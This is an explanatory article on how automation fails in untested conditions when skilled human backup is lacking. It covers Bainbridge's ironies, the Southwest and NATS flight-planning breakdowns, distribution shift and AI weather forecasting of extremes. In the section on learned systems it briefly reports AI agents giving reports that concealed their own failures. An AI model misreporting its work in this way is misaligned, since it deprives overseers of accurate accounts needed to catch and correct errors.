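# Automation failure in unfamiliar conditions when no skilled person can take over

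## The problem and its basic terms

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Most automated systems are reliable in the conditions their makers expected. In other conditions they can fail abruptly, and organisations then rely on people to notice, take over and fix the problem. This becomes less dependable as automation spreads, because people who no longer do a job tend to lose the ability to do it, and employers keep fewer of them. A fault that practised staff would once have contained may then spread. Psychologists and engineers described this problem in process plants and cockpits before modern artificial intelligence, and researchers now raise it about software that writes code and acts on its users' behalf.

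### An airline loses track of its crews

In December 2022, a winter storm that was worse than forecast hit Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest Airlines' two largest stations. The airline cancelled almost every flight at both for more than a day. A quarter of its flight crews began work at those airports, generally on three-day assignments, so each cancelled departure left later flights elsewhere without a crew. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the crew software never stopped running. He said it could reassign crews only if their current assignments were up to date, and the schedulers could not keep up with the changes.

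They fell back on pencil and paper. Southwest cancelled 16,700 flights and stranded about two million passengers, according to Murray (2023), who led the pilots' union, in testimony also titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The airline did not lack pilots, since between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers on its own planes. It recovered only after cutting its schedule by two-thirds for three days.

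The two witnesses disagreed about the cause. Watterson described a combination of challenges the company had not faced before. Murray pointed out that other airlines had used the same crew tool through the same storm without trouble, and that thunderstorms in Florida had set off a similar breakdown at Southwest in October 2021. Murray's account is more convincing. More generally, a situation can be familiar to staff and still be more than their software can handle.

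### Terms

The *tested range* of a system is the set of conditions its makers trained, designed and tested it for. The term applies to rule-based software, which follows instructions that people wrote, and to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Southwest's crew tools handled ordinary disruption, but a backlog of thousands of late changes was outside their range. Two narrower terms apply to learned systems. An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike those in the training data, such as a night photograph given to a classifier trained on daylight ones. *Distribution shift* is a change, after training, in the mix or nature of the cases a system receives. It can happen even if no single case is unusual, as when the average age of a clinic's patients rises over the years.

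*Human backup* means people who can, in the time available, do the work without the automation or diagnose and restore it. Their *manual capacity* is the rate at which they can do the work while the automation is down, often given as a share of the automated rate. *Takeover* is the transfer of control from machine to person, which starts when the person notices the fault and ends when they are acting effectively. *Deskilling* is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Some systems have a *safe stop*, which halts them or hands the case to a person when their uncertainty is high.

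The remaining terms describe how harm spreads. A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure stops the whole system because nothing independent can replace it. The dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage trade association, defines it similarly under *Single Point Of Failure*. In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail together because they share a fault or meet the same trigger. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads or disables others. Electricity engineers use the word for an uncontrolled, successive loss of parts of the grid, as in the Harvard Electricity Policy Group's *Cascading*. Southwest's breakdown was also a cascade, but it spread through crews rather than power lines.

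### Counting the loss

Whether automation leaves an organisation safer depends on four quantities multiplied together:

expected loss = chance of unfamiliar conditions × chance the system fails in them × chance that nobody rescues it × size of the loss

"Unfamiliar" means outside the tested range, and "expected" means averaged over many repetitions. Each chance assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the third factor is the share of failures that nobody rescues. The size of the loss is the average over those unrescued failures. With these definitions, the product is correct even when the factors influence one another, as they usually do.

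The method comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* explains that an event tree starts with an event that challenges the plant and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Each path ends in safe recovery or a damaged core. A University of Idaho textbook includes operator interventions among the steps. The formula above covers the one path through such a tree on which everything goes wrong.

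Suppose an organisation has 100 failures a year and its staff recover from 90 of them. After it automates, failures fall to 10, but the staff gradually leave or forget how to do the work, and nobody recovers from any of the failures, so the organisation still has 10 unrecovered failures a year.

| | Failures a year | Share nobody rescues | Unrescued failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 10% | 10 |
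| After automation | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The tenfold gain in reliability has not reduced the number of unrescued failures, which do the most harm. It does save money, because rescued failures also have a cost and there are now fewer of them. If each rescued failure costs 1 unit and each unrescued one 50, the annual loss falls from 590 to 500.

Clustering can undo that gain. When ten failures happen on one morning instead of on ten separate days, they require the same spare parts and the same few experts at once, and each may make the others worse. In this example, the advantage disappears once clustering raises the loss per unrescued failure slightly, from 50 to 59.

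The same arithmetic gives the strongest argument for automating. The unrescued share cannot exceed 100%, so if people used to miss one failure in ten, any automation that cuts failures more than tenfold leaves fewer unrescued ones, even with no human backup. If people used to miss only one in a hundred, automation has to cut failures more than a hundredfold to guarantee this. Much of the disagreement over human backup is about which of these situations a given industry is in, and whether its failures happen one at a time or together.

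*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI system's capability, how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, how often it works. Only greater reliability directly reduces how often the system fails. Greater capability gives an employer more reason to shift work away from people, because keeping them involved then means giving up more output.

In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), the second and third factors move in opposite directions. The paper's illustration is an organisation that uses an automated checker to help find errors in work. With the least informative checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, the organisation does no routine practice, and it catches 99.3% of errors while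 the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. Retraining then closes most of the gap within ten periods. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of a real organisation. The organisation's choice is still reasonable, because a better checker reduces the lowest overall cost it can achieve, counting both errors and training.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. In the plants she had in mind, automatic control might handle normal running and shutdown, while operators handled start-up and anything abnormal. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

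In "Ironies of Automation," Bainbridge argues that designers try to remove the operator, whom they regard as unreliable, but that designers' own errors become a major source of operating trouble. Designers also automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit a person. The operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

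Taking over requires physical skill and knowledge of the process. An experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. Operators develop it only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

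Even a skilled person needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find out. Someone called to an emergency does not have that time and must act on very little information.

People also struggle to monitor automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers may require operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The owner also installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

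Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and how easily and cheaply the system can be stopped. A plant should shut itself down where that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight cannot do this. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if management found that laughable, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

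Some of this rests on experiments she cites and some on observation and reasoning. The remark about training is tentative, and how quickly skills fade is a question for later studies of pilots, doctors and others.

### From control rooms to learned systems

Most of Bainbridge's points concern people and apply to any kind of automation. Someone who stops diagnosing faults loses practice whether a fixed program or a trained model has taken over the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues report that in 2026 AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google, with engineers approving it. Those engineers have the supervisory job Bainbridge described. They could lose a good deal of knowledge about how programs go wrong, though little manual dexterity. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's point about generations to them, arguing that today's supervisors learned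 by doing the work but their successors may not get the chance.

She worried that people's attention would lapse when they watched screens on which nothing happens. With AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own, attention also lapses because users often have too much to look at. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request for permission after another stop reading what they approve.

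Learned systems make her advice to designers harder to follow. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and, where a person must check their decisions, to make those decisions by methods the person can follow. A control-room display can show the target value beside the actual one, but a long report or a block of code often has no single right answer to compare it with. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users mistook fluent writing for accurate writing and agents gave reports that concealed their own failures. Developers also cannot list everything an agent might do, so the limits of its tested range are unclear. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) likewise argues that the original warnings still apply and adds new ones, including that an AI system's limitations are opaque to the people who work with it.

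Halting a program that drafts code is usually less disruptive than halting a refinery, so a safe stop may be possible more often, at least until other work depends on the program hour by hour.

### Three ways backup can be missing

A person listed as backup for an automated system may be unable to take over, because they have lost the skill or never had it. In August 2023 the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, began using bus routes that an outside company had designed with optimisation software. On the first day the last child got home at 10 p.m., and the district cancelled six days of classes (Blad, 2023, *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*). When the company had asked how many seconds to allow per stop, a district employee answered "60?", and the company used 30. Auditors from Prismatic Services thought the question mark probably meant that the employee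 did not know the figure then in use, and they found that the transport department had no routing expertise of its own (*An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*). They also blamed poor planning, and did not establish whether the district had ever had such expertise.

In other cases a skilled person exists but cannot act in time. The expert may be at home, as in the British flight-planning failure of August 2023, or in the room but unaware of the system's current state. Gan and Gan distinguish between an expert who has not been following events, an expert whose competence has decayed, and a reviewer who simply defers to the machine. Deference also delays takeover, which cannot begin until somebody doubts the output.

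In other cases, skilled people are available but there are too few of them. Southwest's schedulers were skilled and at work, but they could not make changes by hand nearly fast enough to keep up with the storm. More practice would have helped little. The airline needed more schedulers, better tools or fewer flights, and it eventually cut flights. Louisville's shortage called for hiring and training, which take months or years. When an expert arrives too late, the remedy is earlier warning or a process that can wait. A test that catches one kind of gap can miss another. For example, an exercise in which a scheduler repairs one broken crew assignment tests skill, but not whether the staff could cope if thousands broke in a weekend.

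## A complete example: the British flight-planning failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England and Wales, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the software that processes flight plans for British airspace. Controllers kept directing aircraft, but staff had to type in flight details by hand, at less than a tenth of the usual rate. Over 700,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed.

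NATS, the company that runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing the UK, investigated its own failure. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, also appointed an independent panel, whose findings are in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The two accounts agree on almost all the facts but differ on how much better the design could have been.

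### One code for two places

An airline's flight plan describes the route as a list of waypoints, which are map positions with short codes. Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, converts each plan to a European format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries on the route. NATS's software then picks out the British part for controllers.

The Paris plan followed all the international rules. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the exit point in the airline's original plan. It wasn't there, because Eurocontrol had added it later. As designed, the software then tried the next waypoint beyond the border, which was also missing from the original plan. The one after that was Deauville, in France, with the code DVL. The software found DVL in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000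 nautical miles from Deauville and much earlier in the flight.

The software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It had no way to handle this result, so it disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers bad data. A secondary system took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too. Both had disconnected within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. The secondary system had its own room, power supply and data feed, and could have replaced a broken machine. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it could not protect against a fault that both systems shared.

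The software was rule-based, but every step of this failure could also happen with machine learning. An unusual input fell outside the tested range, the backup failed with the original, the available staff could do only a fraction of the work, and the disruption spread to airlines whose own systems were working. The cause was easier to find because the software was rule-based, so engineers could trace it to particular missing lines of code.

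### The missing rule and the lost check

NATS stressed how rare the trigger was. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, one on each side of British airspace, with the later one close to the exit point. The airline's plan had to list the earlier waypoint but omit both the later one and the exit point. NATS argued that no test programme could cover every such combination.

That is true, but duplicate codes were a familiar problem in aviation, and NATS's own design document had told the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, how to deal with them. The manufacturer left that rule out of the code, and neither company's tests exposed the gap. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel expected the two companies only to check that the software did what the specification required, which is a much more reasonable demand than testing every combination. NATS acknowledged that it had not turned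 all the steps in its document into formal requirements. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would also have needed those requirements.

In June 2024, after the panel had finished its main report, a NATS engineer ran the same flight plan through the original 2018 version of the software. A separate check in that version caught the impossible route and passed the plan to staff, and the software carried on processing the others. NATS had not known that the check existed. Frequentis Comsoft had rewritten much of the program in 2021 to suit a change in the airspace managed from Prestwick, in Scotland, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had tested the new version with more than 400,000 flight plans, but none contained the combination that caused the failure.

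This discovery weakens NATS's defence of the shutdown. The company had told the panel that the software could not practically set one bad plan aside and continue, partly because it could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, but the 2018 version did set this plan aside. The test also supports the panel's earlier conclusion that the system should have been able to quarantine such data.

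### Finding the fault

The times below are in British Summer Time, one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and manual entry begins |
| 09:06 | On-site engineers contact the on-call engineer |
| 10:12 | The on-call engineer agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | The on-call engineer arrives |
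| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS and the manufacturer hold their first call |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the plan |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

NATS had four levels of engineering support, and the people who knew the most about the software were the hardest to reach. The engineers on site around the clock each covered 50 to 60 systems. More specialised engineers covered about five systems each, but on public holidays they were on call at home, because NATS planned their shifts around maintenance work rather than air traffic. Design experts worked office hours and were not on the roster. The last resort was the manufacturer.

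The on-call engineer first tried to help remotely. When that failed, he drove for about an hour and a half to restart the hardware in person. The restarts failed too, because each one delivered the Paris plan again and shut the software down. Engineers had set up a queue to hold back new flight plans, but the Paris plan was already in a different queue, which resent its contents whenever the connection came back. Staff believed that no plans were getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and searched for a more complicated fault.

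NATS's engineers understood the processing software and the message system that fed it, but they knew less about how the two worked together. Engineers at Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both, found the answer within about 30 minutes by their own estimate, or 20 by NATS's. NATS had taken more than three hours to ask its design expert and more than four to ask the manufacturer. Staff on the incident calls had suggested doing so earlier, but the team kept working on the technical detail, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident.

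An earlier call would have helped, though perhaps less than one might expect from those 30 minutes. Restoring the service took 108 minutes from the first call with the manufacturer, including safety tests and a delay over a password that one server could not verify. To avoid the first flight limits at that pace, NATS would have had to call by 09:12, only six minutes after it first contacted the on-call engineer. The manufacturer also said that NATS's earlier work had helped it eliminate possible causes.

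NATS made a similar calculation about the engineer's journey. Without the journey, the solution would have come at about 11:23, still too late to change the decision to impose limits. However, automatic processing would have returned at about 12:52, before the tightest limit began. The journey therefore probably made the restrictions longer and more severe, though it did not cause them.

NATS also had a reason not to call the manufacturer about every fault. If it did, its own engineers might lose experience and confidence in solving problems. This is Bainbridge's concern about operators, applied to the people who repair the system.

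### Sixty plans an hour

Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software processed 800 in a typical busy hour. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, but plans arrived through a single printer, in a format that staff had to translate. Prestwick also had terminals, but staff there were trained only to make minor edits. NATS had set up manual entry to correct the few plans that the software rejected on a normal day.

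The system that supplies controllers' screens also held a reserve of plans for the next four hours, but these went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff spent most of their effort correcting data for flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be more changes than people could enter, however much data the system had stored. Some of its staff had expected limits only near the end of the four hours.

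The safety arrangements worked. The software shut down safely, and the flight limits kept traffic within what controllers could handle. NATS checked its radar data and safety reports and found no safety event caused by the failure, which the Civil Aviation Authority's panel called a significant achievement by the staff. About three-quarters of the expected flights still operated. Staff found 365 flights that could safely go ahead outside the limits.

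The harm fell on travellers instead. Some airlines and airports first heard of the problem from the news, and nobody could tell them when it would end, so airlines cancelled flights. By 20:30, more than two hours after the last limit ended, forecasts showed four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, compared with about 20 normally. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, later flights were full, and some passengers did not finish their journeys until the following weekend.

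### What 15 million successful plans proved

The software had processed more than 15 million plans before this one, but that record supports only a modest conclusion about its reliability. If each plan has the same independent chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of *n* plans in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With *n* at 15 million, the record rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 5 million.

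The system handled roughly 3 million plans a year, so a rate of one shutdown per 5 million plans would mean a shutdown about every 20 months. Five years without a shutdown could not rule out that rate.

Even this bound holds only if future traffic resembles past traffic and the software stays the same. The Los Angeles–Paris flight had operated before without trouble, but its exact track varied from day to day. The 15 million plans also include those the software processed before its 2021 rewrite, when it still had the check that would have caught the error. If the later version processed half of them, the bound for that version is only about 1 in 2.5 million.

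### Whether more staff would have been worth the money

The panel put the total cost of the incident at £75m to £100m, of which airlines bore about £65m. It asked NATS what a much larger manual backup would cost. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could provide 80% of the software's capacity for £10.75m a year.

Dividing the cost of the incident by the annual cost of the staff shows that they would pay for themselves if they prevented the whole loss and such an event happened more than about once every seven to nine years. If they prevented half the loss, it would have to happen more than about once every three and a half to four and a half years. In its comparison of delays, the panel identified two very significant British equipment failures, in 2013 and 2023. On that record, the staff would cost slightly more than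 they saved even if they prevented the whole loss each time, and people typing flight plans could not have helped with every kind of equipment failure.

NATS also objected that manual entry on such a scale would produce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. Airlines change more of their plans during disruption, which would add to the work when people have to do it by hand. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel agreed that full or substantial manual backup was not justified on either safety or cost grounds, but recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements.

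Another option was to keep specialised engineers on site at both centres around the clock. NATS estimated that this would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5m to £16.9m a year. It doubted that the extra staff would stay expert, because its existing specialists built their knowledge by working on projects, while the new ones would mostly be waiting for faults. The panel thought year-round cover might not be justified, but saw a case for it in summer and at other busy times. In this incident, an engineer on site would not have had to travel in, but might still have needed the manufacturer's help. Better handling of a single bad flight plan would have helped more and probably cost much less.

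NATS had little financial reason to pay for either kind of cover. Its penalty for the year's delays was about £1.8m, roughly what the extra data-entry staff would cost for two months. Airlines and their passengers bore most of the loss, and they had no say in how many people NATS kept on duty.

### What changed afterwards

NATS filtered out similar plans at once and installed a permanent software fix three weeks later. The panel made 34 recommendations. Besides the staffing changes, it asked NATS to review its software testing and its use of identical software in backup systems. It also asked the regulator to consider lost airspace capacity, as well as safety, when choosing which systems to audit. The regulator had not audited the 2021 rewrite because it thought significant new safety risks unlikely. The failure caused no safety incident, so the regulator was right about safety, but it had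 not considered the disruption a safe shutdown could cause.

By December 2025, 32 recommendations were closed or part of continuing work, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The industry held its first joint rehearsal of a major incident in February 2025 and planned to repeat it every year. The regulator accepted a new command structure and revised job roles as meeting the recommendation on engineering cover, and its summary mentions no increase in on-site engineers. It also credited NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption. A decision on stronger financial incentives is not due until 2028.

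The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) closed the last two recommendations, one of which was to keep as much airspace capacity as possible during a failure. For that recommendation, NATS cited measures including a new post, the Traffic Volume Manager.

The panel also found that nearly all the staff who understood the existing flight-data systems would have retired by 2030. NATS plans to replace those systems in the same year, after missing an earlier target of 2015. If the replacement is delayed again, NATS will have to run the old systems with almost nobody left who knows how to repair them.

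## Why systems fail in conditions they were not trained or tested for

The developers of a learned system supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. The same numbers determine what the system does with an input unlike any of the examples, although nobody chose them with that input in mind. There are no missing lines of code for engineers to find, as there were in the British flight-planning software.

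### What a low error rate guarantees

Suppose the training examples come from a distribution P, which gives the probability of each combination of an input x and its correct outcome y. Training looks for a model f with a low average loss, where the loss is a number, never negative, for how wrong a single answer is:

error under P = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

E_P means the average over the cases that P produces. Developers estimate this error on examples that they kept out of training, but those usually come from P too. Once the system is in use, its cases come from another distribution, Q, and its users experience a different average:

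error under Q = E_Q[loss(f(x), y)]

If Q changes only how common each case is, the error rate under P limits the error rate under Q. When no case is more than W times as likely under Q as under P, the error rate under Q is at most W times the error rate under P. For example, a system that is wrong 0.1% of the time under P is wrong at most 5% of the time under Q if no case becomes more than fifty times as common.

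The guarantee does not hold for cases that never occur under P, because no finite W covers them. Two models can give the same answers to every input P can produce and different answers to all others. If those other inputs make up 30% of Q, one model could get all of them right and the other all of them wrong, and no test on examples from P could show which was which. Tests of rule-based software, such as NATS's, have the same limit.

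Many new inputs follow the same patterns as old ones, and a model that has learned those patterns will handle them. People have to find out by experiment whether a model has learned them.

### Changes in inputs, frequencies and relations

Sometimes the inputs or outcomes are new. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the area around Dubai in twelve hours. The highest figure for that area in the training data of three leading AI weather models was 33 millimetres, according to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026).

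In other cases the conditions are familiar and only their frequency changes. Heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*. A heatwave that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another, so a model's average error can rise without any new kind of weather if the model is less accurate on hot days and those days become more common.

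The relation between input and outcome can also change. In the tropics, storms with lower central pressure have stronger winds, but in the middle latitudes the link is much looser, and low pressure often comes with light winds. A rule derived from tropical storms to estimate wind from pressure would fail in the middle latitudes, even if every pressure reading was within the range found in the tropics.

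Developers can correct for a change in how often each kind of case occurs by giving the rarer cases more weight in training. This does not help with cases that are missing from the data. If the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed, adding more of the old data can make the system less accurate.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut feature is something in the input that predicts the outcome in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model can then detect serious illness quite well by recognising X-rays from that machine. It will fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Testing the model on X-rays from the first hospital will not reveal the problem, because they contain the same shortcut.

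Another model trained on the same pictures might rely on the patients' lungs, and a third on a mixture of the two. All three could have the same test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described how one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. The random numbers used at the start of training may alone determine which model a developer gets. To choose between the models, the developer needs cases where the cues point to different diagnoses, such as healthy people X-rayed with the portable machine.

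### How an average hides the weakness

If a system is right on 99.5% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 1% of its cases are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 99.0%. That unfamiliar 1% produces about half of all its errors. If a crisis makes half its cases unfamiliar, accuracy falls to about 75%.

A larger test helps only to a limited extent, because most of the cases it adds are familiar. Among 1,000 cases from ordinary use, about ten are unfamiliar. If the system gets five of those ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on unfamiliar cases is about 19% to 81%.

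In weather forecasting, a model's average score can hide how it performs in rare conditions. Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in a global simulation, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared two AI models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, whose scores differed by about 1% over the whole globe, but around cyclones GenCast was 3–5% better for most of the forecast period. An average over cyclones can also hide a weakness. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicts typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models do, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it is less accurate than they are for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

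### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting offers unusually good evidence of how systems perform in unfamiliar conditions, because forecasters have decades of records and soon learn whether a forecast was right. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and they now match or beat physics-based models on standard measures of accuracy.

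Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created an unfamiliar condition for FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They removed from its training data every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on a scale that ends at 5. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data, one that lost as much data but kept the strong storms, and two that each lost strong storms from only one ocean region. They trained five copies of each of the five versions and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

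| Strong storms in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All, with full data | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with a quarter less data | About the same |
| None from the region under test | Worse than with full data, but many storms reached Category 5 pressures |
| None anywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms went below 970 |

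When the version without strong storms started from an already strong storm, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it did about as well as the full version on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the strong storms. The control version rules out the smaller amount of data as the explanation.

The models did generalise from one ocean to another. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that region performed about as well as the one trained on the full data. All the training sets included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Different physical processes drive those storms, so the model would have had to learn a different relation between pressure and wind.

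The Dubai rainfall fits this pattern. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, far above the highest local value in their training data. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than that local maximum. In the Dubai paper, Sun and colleagues attribute the high forecasts to "translocation", meaning that the models learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. They did not retrain the models from scratch without those other storms, so the case for translocation is weaker here than in the cyclone experiment.

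### The dispute over broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI weather models on almost 250,000 readings from 2020 that broke the local record for heat, cold or wind in a given calendar month. Most of the AI models beat the leading European physics model on ordinary weather, but the physics model beat all of them on the records at nearly every forecast length. The AI forecasts also fell further short when records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the AI forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

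Van Velthoven and colleagues replied that such a shortfall can appear without any cap. The models in the April study each gave a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that each day's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 40°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and forecasts 40°C. On days above 41°C, the actual average is about 41.5°C, so the forecast looks 1.5 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it looks 2.4 degrees too low. The apparent error grows because the researcher picked the hottest days afterwards.

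They therefore tested four AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, these systems did 18–34% better than the European physics ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. The results for wind were less clear, and one of the four systems did 29% worse than the physics ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI did better on record heat in every region and at every forecast length tested, and confirmed this against weather station measurements.

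Some of this advantage comes from the AI systems avoiding false alarms. For one system, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain on heat records came from occasions when no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is little evidence of how well the system forecasts the records that are broken. The advantage also depended on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the European centre's own analyses, three of the four AI systems generally lost their advantage at the threshold for a heat record, though they mostly regained it for records broken by a wide margin.

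Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines why the results conflict. It found that AI models forecast extremes too rarely and lose points mostly for misses, while the physics model forecasts them more often and loses points mostly for false alarms. The physics model tends to score better when the test includes only extremes that happened, and the AI models generally score better when false alarms also count. Which error is worse depends on the user, but a few extra false alarms are worth accepting where precautions cost little compared with the damage.

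The replies make the idea of a general cap on AI forecasts hard to defend. They do not overturn the cyclone experiment, because it removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole world, while a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else in the data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would be the best test of whether the limit still holds, but it would take a lot of computing. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four processors, and newer models need much more computing.

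Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather outside the training data better than data-driven models do. They described the evidence on such records as narrower than that on other extremes. Their formal review excluded preprints, so it did not count the replies by Van Velthoven's and Wessel's teams.

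Better training data can remove some weaknesses. In 2025, Google's FGN model predicted cyclone positions more accurately than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues compared, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. ERA5 itself underestimates peak winds. A newer system, WeatherNext Cyclones, was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts that the leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

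### Language models and simple questions

Developers of language models train them on large amounts of text and many kinds of task so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. This has worked very well in some fields. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded answers to six sets of physics problems, the best models scored close to the maximum on the leading sets. Faults in the tests, such as wrong reference answers, accounted for 63% of the apparent errors the experts examined.

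A model that solves hard problems can still be unreliable on easy ones. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a test of 544 elementary questions in text and images. In one example, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The test measures whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google reported that leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months, but it also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

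Asking a model the same question several times can expose errors that occur by chance. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, the model would get five tries in a row right on only about 86% of questions. One customer getting a good answer would therefore not show that the next hundred customers asking the same question would all get one. If the model always failed on the same few questions, repetition would hardly lower the score.

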